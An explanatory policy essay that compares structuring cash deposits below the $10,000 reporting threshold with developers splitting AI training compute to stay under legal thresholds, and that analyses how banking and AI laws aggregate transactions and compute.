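# Structuring cash transactions below reporting thresholds as a precedent for splitting AI training compute

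## Reporting thresholds for cash and for AI training

Structuring means arranging cash transactions so that a bank will not report them to the government. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer who wants to avoid the report can bring in the same money in smaller amounts. Since the 1980s, Congress and the Treasury have responded with rules for adding split transactions together, a duty on banks to report customers who appear to be splitting them, and a criminal ban on the splitting itself. Newer laws on artificial intelligence also use a threshold. They apply to a model, or to the company behind it, once the computation used to train the model passes a set amount. A developer could divide or disguise that computation to stay under the threshold, so some AI policy researchers have looked to the banking rules as a precedent. How far the precedent helps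 depends on how each system works.

### The $10,000 report

The cash rule comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which President Richard Nixon signed in October 1970. The Act requires financial institutions to keep records and file reports. Congress wanted these reports to be "highly useful" to law enforcement, but the Act did not set the amount above which a bank must report a cash transaction. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a regulation it finalized in 1972.

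Banks report large cash transactions by filing a currency transaction report, or CTR. The current rule, *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), requires a report for every deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment that involves more than $10,000 in currency. A deposit of exactly $10,000 does not require a report. Currency here means physical cash, so the rule does not cover checks or wire transfers of any size. The bank must file within 15 days after the transaction, under eCFR's *Filing of reports*.

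Banks, casinos and money services businesses such as check cashers file CTRs. According to GAO, the institution first determines that a transaction needs a report, often from an automated alert. It then verifies the identity of the person at the counter and collects that person's name, address and taxpayer number. If the money belongs to someone else, it also collects the owner's details. The institution, rather than the customer, then sends the form electronically to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act.

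A CTR does not imply wrongdoing. A bank will file one when a supermarket deposits its weekend takings, for example. The reports go into a FinCEN database that police, prosecutors, financial regulators and intelligence agencies can search for leads or for a name and address. American institutions filed roughly 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or about 46,000 a day. By contrast, a financial institution files a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity, including an attempt to avoid CTRs.

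A reporting threshold invites splitting because the customer knows where it is and decides how large each transaction will be. Cash is also easy to divide. Two deposits of $6,000 put the same $12,000 in the account as a single deposit would, and require only a second trip to the bank. Egan and Heim (2023) recount the history of cash reporting as a lesson for AI regulators in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. On this account, people began splitting their cash in earnest once banks were actually filing reports, so an apparent lack of evasion around a new reporting threshold may only mean that the threshold is not yet enforced.

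The $10,000 threshold has never changed. GAO calculates that, adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting it would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a bill text from January 2026, would have the Treasury raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department was considering higher thresholds for CTRs and SARs, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

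### What counts as structuring

The Treasury Department added a definition of structuring to its regulations in 1989. Under the current text in the eCFR, a person structures a transaction by conducting, or attempting to conduct, one or more transactions in currency "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements." The definition applies whether the person acts alone, with others or on behalf of others. It covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, and the total need not exceed $10,000 at any single institution on any single day.

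Whether cash deposits count as structuring depends on their purpose. Suppose a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on a Monday and another $9,900 on the Wednesday. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, gives this example to warn banks against assuming that structuring has occurred. The customer may run a shop that takes in about that much every two days. A bank should look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer before deciding whether the pattern is suspicious. The same two deposits are structuring if the customer had all $19,800 on Monday and held half of it back to avoid a CTR. A single deposit can also be structuring, for example if someone with $12,000 deposits $9,500 and keeps the rest at home to avoid a CTR.

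People often call any structuring "smurfing," but in its narrower sense the word means structuring in which several people each make some of the small transactions. The federal definition of structuring covers this without a separate term, because it includes acting "in conjunction with, or on behalf of, other persons."

Structuring is different from money laundering, although the two often occur together. A launderer tries to make the proceeds of crime look legitimate. If those proceeds start out as cash, the launderer has to get them into the banking system, and FFIEC expects some form of structuring in nearly every such scheme unless the launderer smuggles the cash abroad or mixes it with the takings of a real business. But the definition of structuring doesn't depend on where the money came from. A restaurant owner who deposits her legal earnings $9,000 at a time to avoid government forms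 is structuring, even though she isn't laundering money.

### Counting the computation in a training run

The corresponding quantity in AI law is training compute, the amount of computation used to produce a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP, a quantity, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a speed; they differ as miles differ from miles per hour. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so a developer would need about 29,000 such chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time.

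For the language models that these laws mainly concern, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Seferis and Fist (2026) also use 6N for the two passes together in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

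Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well below the American thresholds of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size.

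The formula also shows why training compute can be split into pieces, as cash can. For a model of a given size, compute is proportional to the number of tokens. If a developer stops halfway, saves the partly trained model and later resumes from the saved copy, each half uses half of the FLOP, and the finished model is much the same as if the run had never paused.

### Why laws use compute, and where they draw the line

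Legislators would like to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and tests of dangerous abilities are hard to standardize even afterward. Training compute is a substitute that developers can estimate in advance. Larger models trained on more data tend to perform better, a pattern described by scaling laws. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add in *Governing Through the Cloud* that new capabilities and their risks are likely to appear first in the models that take the most compute to train. Compute is also practical to measure. Companies that rent out AI chips bill by the hour, and Egan and Heim point out that anyone who knows the type of chip and the hours can work out the total FLOP without seeing the customer's code or data. A high threshold also spares small developers. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model,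 whose training they put at about $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified at the time.

Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. Egan and Heim themselves mention specialized models that need little compute but still raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Algorithms are also improving, and Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Inflation has had the opposite effect on the $10,000 cash threshold, which covers transactions of ever smaller real value. Compute budgets have been growing too, so a fixed FLOP threshold can catch more developers each year while also missing models as capable as those it once would have caught.

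The AI training thresholds now in law, and two that are not, differ by up to a factor of 100. The highest first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The lowest comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI systems.

| Instrument | Line | Status | What crossing it triggers |
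|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Rescinded January 2025 | The developer had to report the training run and its safety-test results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Transparency reports and incident reports; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
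| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Proposal | A ban on the training run |

Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits.

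California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold to define which developers it covers. It applies to a "frontier developer," which the National Law Review explains as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A developer below the threshold has no obligations under the Act. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, a developer above it must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

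The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities," and training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it does. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes how a company above the threshold can try to rebut that presumption by showing from the model's abilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer who split a training run to stay under 10^25 FLOP would therefore gain less in Europe than if compute were the only test, provided that the Commission found out what the model could do. Neither the CTR rule nor SB 53 has a similar provision for cases below its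 threshold. A $9,900 cash transaction never requires a CTR by itself, though suspicion may lead the bank to file a SAR.

The California and European laws also differ from cash reporting in that the developer reports on itself, while a bank reports on its customer.

### Where the comparison came from

The banking analogy entered AI policy as a response to that gap. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the United States treat compute providers, the companies that rent out AI hardware, roughly like banks. Under "know your customer" rules, a provider would have to establish who was renting the hardware, who owned or controlled the customer's company and what the computation was for, and report high-risk cases to the government. These checks would be required for customers above a compute threshold, and the provider would track each account's total use so that it could start them before the customer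 reached the threshold.

Egan and Heim took both their remedy and the evasion they expected from banking. They wrote that a customer could break a large project into sub-projects that each fell below the reporting line, and they called this by the banking term, structuring. They thought providers' existing fraud checks could catch one customer posing as several. For a customer who spread purchases over several providers, they suggested that the providers share information, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict this among competitors. They make one error in their legal history, crediting the PATRIOT Act of 2001 with making structuring a crime. That statute only extended an existing ban to more kinds of orders and records, as FFIEC's appendix shows.

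Heim and colleagues, including Egan, took up the idea the following year in a longer study of compute providers. They complained that oversight of advanced AI often depends on what AI companies choose to report about themselves, and they wanted providers to independently check the amount and type of a customer's computation. Type matters because the same chips can train a model, run a finished one for users (inference) or simulate the weather. In discussing type, they argued that a customer with strong financial, criminal or political reasons to avoid oversight might disguise a job, much as criminals break up bank transactions to avoid automatic reports. This parallel is looser than the one Egan and Heim had drawn, because it concerns disguising a computation rather than dividing it.

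Seferis and Fist put the two ideas under one name. They define compute structuring as a technique in which developers "split or modify compute workloads for the purpose of avoiding regulation," a workload being a computing job. They credit an earlier survey of open problems in AI governance, by Reuel and colleagues, for the concept, and they compare it directly with the splitting of financial transactions. They distinguish three forms:

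- Jobs in sequence: the developer cuts one long training run into shorter ones, each of which continues from the partly trained model that the last one left.
- Jobs in parallel: several accounts or providers each carry part of the same run at the same time and exchange updates as they go.
- Disguised jobs: the developer makes training look like some other use of the hardware, such as inference or a scientific simulation.

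Sequential jobs are the closest match to the customer who makes two $6,000 deposits. Seferis and Fist consider them the most straightforward and economical form, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change. Parallel jobs resemble smurfing, except that the parts of a parallel run normally have to exchange large amounts of data throughout, while smurfs need not communicate once they have their cash. Disguise has no real counterpart in splitting cash, because a teller can recognize banknotes. The closest provision in the banking statute is a separate prohibition on causing a bank to file a report that contains a material misstatement.

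All three papers describe the practice as something developers might do. They come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Egan and Heim both worked on the 2024 study, and Fist is an author of the last two papers. The analogy is thus a forecast that developers would evade compute thresholds as people evaded the $10,000 threshold, based on the banking record rather than any pattern of evasion among AI developers.

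Seferis and Fist's definition, like the Treasury's, depends on purpose. This matters a lot in computing because developers routinely divide training for innocent reasons. They save partly trained models and resume from them after a hardware fault, spread a single run over thousands of chips, and return months later to fine-tune a finished model. Two training jobs on one model, each below 10^26 operations, are less suspicious than a shopkeeper's two deposits of $9,900, because they are an ordinary way to build a model. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify whether the two jobs count as one before anyone can ask why the developer ran them separately.

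## How banks add up split cash transactions

A reporting threshold is easy to avoid if each transaction counts on its own. The simplest remedy is an aggregation rule, under which a bank adds certain transactions together and compares the total with the threshold. Nobody has to find out why a customer made two deposits instead of one. If the total is over the threshold, the bank files a currency transaction report (CTR), whether the customer is a grocer who went twice because the safe was full or a drug dealer who was trying to avoid the report.

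### The one-day rule

American banks must follow section 1010.313 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 of cash in, or of cash out, during one business day.

Banks total cash in and cash out separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and withdraws $5,000 in the afternoon has moved $11,000 in cash, but neither total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no report. A withdrawal also doesn't reduce the deposit total, so if the customer deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000, the bank still has to report the $12,000.

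A bank must also count all its domestic branches as one institution. If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day, the deposits count as one deposit of $11,000, and the bank must file a CTR if it knows about both. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a ruling on a question emailed in 2002, applies the same principle to a money transmitter's agents. In the ruling, a customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, so it must file, whether the money is going to one person or two. If one recipient then collects the whole $14,000 in cash, the agent who pays it out must file another CTR.

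Banks add up a customer's cash deposits over one business day. If a customer deposits $9,500 on Monday and another $9,500 on Tuesday, the bank doesn't have to file a CTR for the $19,000 total. The deposits may still be structuring, and the bank can file a SAR. Banks treat deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as if they had arrived on the next business day. A shop that puts $4,000 in the night safe on Saturday and $4,000 on Sunday, then brings $3,000 to the counter on Monday, counts as depositing $11,000 on Monday.

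The words "on behalf of" extend the rule to deposits made for someone else. Suppose three employees each deposit $4,000 for the owner of a restaurant on the same day. The bank must add the deposits together and file a CTR for $12,000 if it knows whose money it is. It will usually know if all three pay into the owner's account, but it may not if they use accounts in their own names. BankersOnline (2006), a trade site for bank staff, advised that banks need not add deposits that three people make into three accounts with different owners. That advice assumes that each person is depositing their own money, so it would not apply if the bank learned that all $12,000 belonged to the restaurant owner.

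A similar problem arises when one person owns several companies. BankersOnline told banks not to add up the cash of separate corporations merely because they have the same owner. Under later guidance from FinCEN (2012), banks still start by treating separately incorporated businesses as separate, but should add their transactions together if the businesses do not operate independently, for example because they share staff and premises or one repeatedly pays another's bills.

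All of this depends on what the bank knows, and the rule for banks does not specify whose knowledge counts. Under the casino version, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, anything an employee learns on the job, including from the casino's own books and logs, counts as the casino's knowledge. FFIEC's manual strongly encourages banks to build systems that add up cash across the whole institution. Without such pressure, a bank with poor records would have to file fewer reports than one with good records.

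### Longer windows and looser links

Other rules add up payments over longer periods or do not specify a period. They also differ in what happens once the total passes the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Window | Who adds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTR rule for US banks | More than $10,000 | One business day | The bank | Report to FinCEN |
| Form 8300 for other US businesses | More than $10,000 | 24 hours; up to 12 months for installments | The business that receives the cash | Report to the tax authority and FinCEN |
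| US record rule for money orders and similar instruments | $3,000 to $10,000 | One business day | The institution that sells them | Identity check and a record |
| Financial Action Task Force standard | More than $15,000 or €15,000 | None fixed | The financial institution | Customer checks |
| EU customer checks, from July 2027 | €10,000 or more | A "specific period," not defined in the regulation | The financial institution or other covered business | Customer checks |
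| EU cash limit, from July 2027 | More than €10,000 | None fixed | The trader | The payment is illegal |

Form 8300 covers businesses such as car dealers and jewelers. Cash payments from one buyer within 24 hours count together automatically. Payments further apart count together if the business knows, or has reason to know, that they are connected. If a buyer pays a dealer $6,000 toward a car in March and the remaining $5,000 in September, the dealer has to file a Form 8300 in September. A bank would not add the same two amounts together under the CTR rule if a customer deposited them six months apart.

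The $3,000 rule covers another way to avoid a CTR. Someone with a lot of cash could use it to buy cashier's checks, money orders or traveler's checks in amounts too small to report. An institution that sells these instruments for $3,000 to $10,000 in cash must therefore verify the buyer's identity and keep a record for five years. Purchases made at the same time count as one, as do separate purchases on the same business day if an employee knows about them. The Treasury can ask for the records, but the seller does not routinely send them.

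The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, has a broader test. Its standard requires financial institutions to identify customers without an ongoing relationship who make large transactions, whether in one operation or in several "that appear to be linked." The standard doesn't define a link, so the definition has to come from national law or the institution itself.

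The European Union partly defined linked transactions in Regulation 2024/1624, most of which applies from July 10, 2027. Transactions are linked if they have the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority has to draft technical standards with more detailed criteria. This approach can catch a customer who splits a transaction across several days, but it requires banks to judge whether transactions are linked, while an American bank can just add up the day's cash transactions.

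The same regulation bans businesses from making or accepting cash payments of more than €10,000 for goods or services, and member states may set a lower limit. Payments that appear to be linked are added together, so a jeweler can't take €6,000 today and €6,000 tomorrow for one watch. The ban does not cover bank deposits. A payment over this limit is illegal, not just reportable, so a buyer with cash has a stronger reason to split it, and the rule on linked payments matters more.

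### Cash spread over several banks

None of these rules requires a bank to count cash deposited at other, unrelated institutions. If a person deposits $9,000 at each of three unrelated banks on one day, no bank has to file a CTR, even though the total is $27,000, because each counts only its own deposits. FinCEN can't find the deposits in its CTR database either, because no one reported them. Such deposits can still be structuring, but investigators would first have to find them.

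Congress created a partial remedy in 1988. Judge Lucy Koh recounts its history in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In response to concerns that launderers were dealing in amounts below $10,000, Congress allowed the Treasury to order financial institutions in a chosen area to report smaller transactions. Each of these geographic targeting orders lasts up to 180 days unless the Treasury renews it, and is confidential by default. The Treasury explained in 1989 that once criminals learned where the stricter requirements applied, they would move to a branch not subject to them.

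In March 2025 FinCEN published such an order, which required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, in Texas and California, to file a CTR for any cash transaction of more than $200. FinCEN chose that figure to include "nearly all cash transactions vulnerable to abuse by drug cartels through structuring," according to an internal memo quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A lower threshold makes splitting cash more laborious, though still possible. Passing $1 million through these businesses without causing a CTR would take 5,000 transactions at the $200 threshold, compared with 100 at the ordinary one.

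A $200 threshold also catches nearly all other customers. Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop that cashes paychecks and sends money transfers, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. Its owner estimated that the order covered at least 99 percent of its transactions and would add 14 to 17 hours of paperwork a day. One Texas business expected to file 3,288 currency transaction reports a month, up from 10. FinCEN estimates that each report takes such businesses about 24 minutes, so filing them would take more than 1,300 hours a month, the work of roughly eight full-time employees.

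During the week the order was in force in San Diego, Novedades also lost 50 to 60 percent of the in-store customers to whom its owner explained the new requirements. Some said they would go to shops in ZIP codes outside the order, and one such shop was five minutes away by car. These customers may all have been law-abiding, but a launderer could make the same trip, or go to a bank, where the order had not lowered the threshold.

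FinCEN had little evidence that the benefits justified these costs. At a hearing in Texas in May 2025, the government conceded that it had no real information on whether FinCEN could act on the new reports, or whether they had revealed anything useful about structuring by cartels. This suggests that FinCEN imposed the requirement without knowing what it would do with the results. It doesn't show that the reports were useless, because the order had taken effect only four weeks earlier.

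The Texas court blocked the order for the businesses in that case. It found that the order probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to invite public comment on most new rules. Another Texas judge adopted the same reasoning in a separate case, described in *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (Tan and Ligon, 2025). A California court blocked the order throughout the Southern District of California, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in July 2026 by two votes to one. Judge Koh wrote for the majority that what FinCEN called an order was probably a general rule, because it applied to a whole class of unnamed businesses, and that FinCEN had failed to consider the cost of compliance. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he found that the shop had not shown irreparable harm.

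The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas injunction on December 7, 2026. According to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that FinCEN appeared to have invented the $200 figure. The internal memo listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, neither on the border.

FinCEN had already raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025, when it extended the order to parts of Arizona. In March 2026 it renewed that threshold and added parts of New Mexico, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026, to March 1, 2027, and covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico. It exempts businesses protected by an injunction against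 the $200 order, so two shops in the same ZIP code can have different thresholds. FinCEN also encourages businesses to file SARs on customers who appear to be evading the $1,000 threshold. The objection that FinCEN wrote a general rule without public comment seems to apply to this version too, although the Ninth Circuit reviewed only the $200 order. FinCEN has been defending a lower threshold at the border while Congress and the Treasury consider raising the national one.

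### Unit, window, party and knowledge

An aggregation rule must specify a unit, a time window, a party and a standard of knowledge. The unit is the thing whose parts the rule adds up. For Form 8300 it can be a single sale, which lets a car dealer count installments for a year without mixing in unrelated purchases. A bank account has no such natural boundary, because deposits can continue for as long as the customer keeps it, so the CTR rule separates totals by date.

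A longer window catches slower splitting but also produces more reports on ordinary customers. A shop that deposits $1,500 in cash every day never reaches a daily threshold of $10,000, but it would cross a weekly threshold of the same amount every week. With a fixed window, customers can also know exactly how long to wait between deposits. An open-ended test avoids that problem but leaves the institution unsure how far back to look.

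The choice of party determines whose transactions count together. If a bank added up only what each individual brought to the counter, a customer could avoid the rule by recruiting friends. If it combined the transactions of every business one person owned, it would file reports on unrelated businesses that each handled modest amounts. Adding up transactions by the person on whose behalf they are made is a sensible compromise, but the bank then needs facts about ownership and control that it can't get from a deposit slip.

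The standard of knowledge determines how hard an institution has to look for connected transactions. A bank responsible only for what it actually knows is protected from blame for hidden connections, but has little reason to search for them. "Reason to know," the standard for connected payments on Form 8300, also covers a business that ignores an obvious link. Neither standard would help with the $9,000 deposits at three banks, because no bank has the records of the other two. To connect the deposits, someone would need access to all three banks' records, or the government would have to collect reports on smaller transactions and add them up itself.

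## How AI laws add up training compute

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all add up computation by model. A developer keeps one total for each model from the first day of training, and it does not reset over time, whereas a bank starts a new total for each customer every business day. On paper, counting by model defeats the simplest kinds of splitting, and nobody has to prove why the developer split the work.

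### One total per model

California's SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." Because both kinds of operation count, a developer can't lower the total by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model."

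The original run is usually pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behavior that earns good scores. The preceding foundation model is the version before the change. The Act doesn't define "material modification".

The clause matters because developers and researchers often leave out the later stages of training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates typically covered only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or later improvements. A developer using that convention could move work from pre-training into fine-tuning and report less compute.

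Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches 10^26 alone, but SB 53 adds them:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Under this wording, splitting the work into sequential or parallel jobs doesn't reduce the total. The sum would still be 1.1 × 10^26 if the developer ran the pre-training as four jobs at four cloud companies and the reinforcement learning as thirty small jobs a year later. A disguised training job also counts because the definition depends on what the computation did, not how the developer labeled it.

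SB 53 also lacks the "if it knows" condition that applies to banks. The duty falls on the developer, who is normally the only party that knows about every job. The duty can begin early because the Act covers a developer who has only begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. In the example, a developer who plans both stages is a frontier developer from the start of the first stage.

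New York adopted the same rule when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. She had signed the original in December 2025. The amended definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), repeat California's counting clause almost word for word. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, points out that work after pre-training could push a model over the threshold even if pre-training alone did not.

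The amendment closed a gap in the original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Under that text, a model was covered only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The cost included only "the final training run," so a developer who trained in stages could have argued that only the last stage counted toward the $100 million. The amended law has no cost test for models, and it counts every stage.

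Illinois uses the California clause as well, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315.

### What Europe counts

The EU AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, this covers everything a developer does "prior to deployment" to make the model more capable. Pre-training and fine-tuning both count, and so does generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces.

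Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can put a model over a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10^24 to generate some of the training text with an older model. The European total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The American statutes don't name synthetic data, so if the figures were ten times larger, a developer could report 9 × 10^25 in California and stay below the 10^26 threshold. A regulator might respond that the total "shall include" the listed stages, which doesn't necessarily exclude others.

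The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also set a lower indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more compute than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather doesn't count as general-purpose, whatever its training compute.

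An annex to the guidelines offers two ways to estimate the total. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips. If 10,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the developer keeps them 40 percent busy for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The architecture-based approach calculates compute from the model and its data, as in the formula C = 6ND. When a run is split, a developer using the hardware approach has to find every cluster that took part and add up their compute. The architecture approach gives the same result wherever the training happened, so it is a useful check on the hardware approach. But 6ND alone would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data or attempts during reinforcement learning.

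A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of expecting that it will. The notice must include the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't wait until training is finished to notify the Commission.

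The European wording is less clear about work done after a model's release, because "prior to deployment" seems to end the count at release. Technology's Legal Edge advises companies to consider whether such work belongs to the original model's lifecycle or creates a new model. California's clause covers "any subsequent" fine-tuning, so a developer who keeps training its own model doesn't face that difficulty.

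### When another company did the first part

Counting compute by model is harder when more than one company trains the same model. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Company B downloads them and trains the model further with 3 × 10^25 operations. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company performed 10^26 by itself.

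Under the California and New York texts, B's model looks like a frontier model, because the total includes "the original training run" and the clause doesn't require B to have carried out that run. Yet B may not be a frontier developer, because the definition applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and B used less than a third of the threshold. On that reading, a frontier model could exist without any frontier developer. But the developer definition could also be read to incorporate the whole counting clause, which would count A's original run toward B's total. Both readings are plausible, and B would have duties only under the second.

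Illinois instead defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications," with no mention of how much that person used. B fits this definition more easily. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the laws cover them. Companies that only host such models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

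Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that, under the European guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines indicate that a change is significant if it takes more than one-third of the original's training compute. Company B added 37.5 percent, so the Commission would treat its version as a new model. B would have to comply at once, without the extra time that the Act gives to models released before August 2025. It would also face the presumption of systemic risk, since even B's own 3 × 10^25 operations exceed the European threshold.

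If B had added 2.5 × 10^25, or 31 percent of the original compute, it would have stayed below the one-third mark. Company C could then add another 2.5 × 10^25 to B's version and also stay below one-third. Together they would have added more than 60 percent. The one-third rule reintroduces a threshold that successive companies can each stay under, even though the Act counts cumulative compute for the model itself.

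The Commission judges each case separately, so it can still find a significant change below one-third. It may need to do so, because Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions fine-tune open models and quickly alter their capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that B may not know how much compute A used. When the rule appeared, the Commission expected few modifications to reach one-third, so the rule probably affected very few companies at the time.

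California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed amount instead, treating a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model. A fixed amount is easier for company B to apply, because B needs to know only its own compute. But it doesn't account for how much compute was used to train the original model. Adding 3 × 10^25 operations would more than double the training compute of a 2 × 10^25 model but increase that of a 10^27 model by only 3 percent.

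### Affiliates, merged models and distillation

Two subsidiaries of the same parent might each carry out 6 × 10^25 operations of one training run. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model in all three states, but it is unclear which company is the developer. SB 53 combines affiliates when testing whether a developer's revenue is above $500 million, but has no such rule for compute. A regulator could argue that the parent used all the compute through its subsidiaries, and a subsidiary could reply that it used only its own share.

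It is harder to argue in New York and Illinois that the two subsidiaries are separate developers. Both states define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert," so the subsidiaries can count as one developer. This phrase has some of the same effect as "on behalf of" in the cash rule. It would also cover companies A and B if they had agreed in advance that A would stop at 8 × 10^25 and B would finish the training, but not if B simply found A's model online. In Europe, duties fall on the provider that places the model on the market, so dividing the training among subsidiaries doesn't reduce the model's total.

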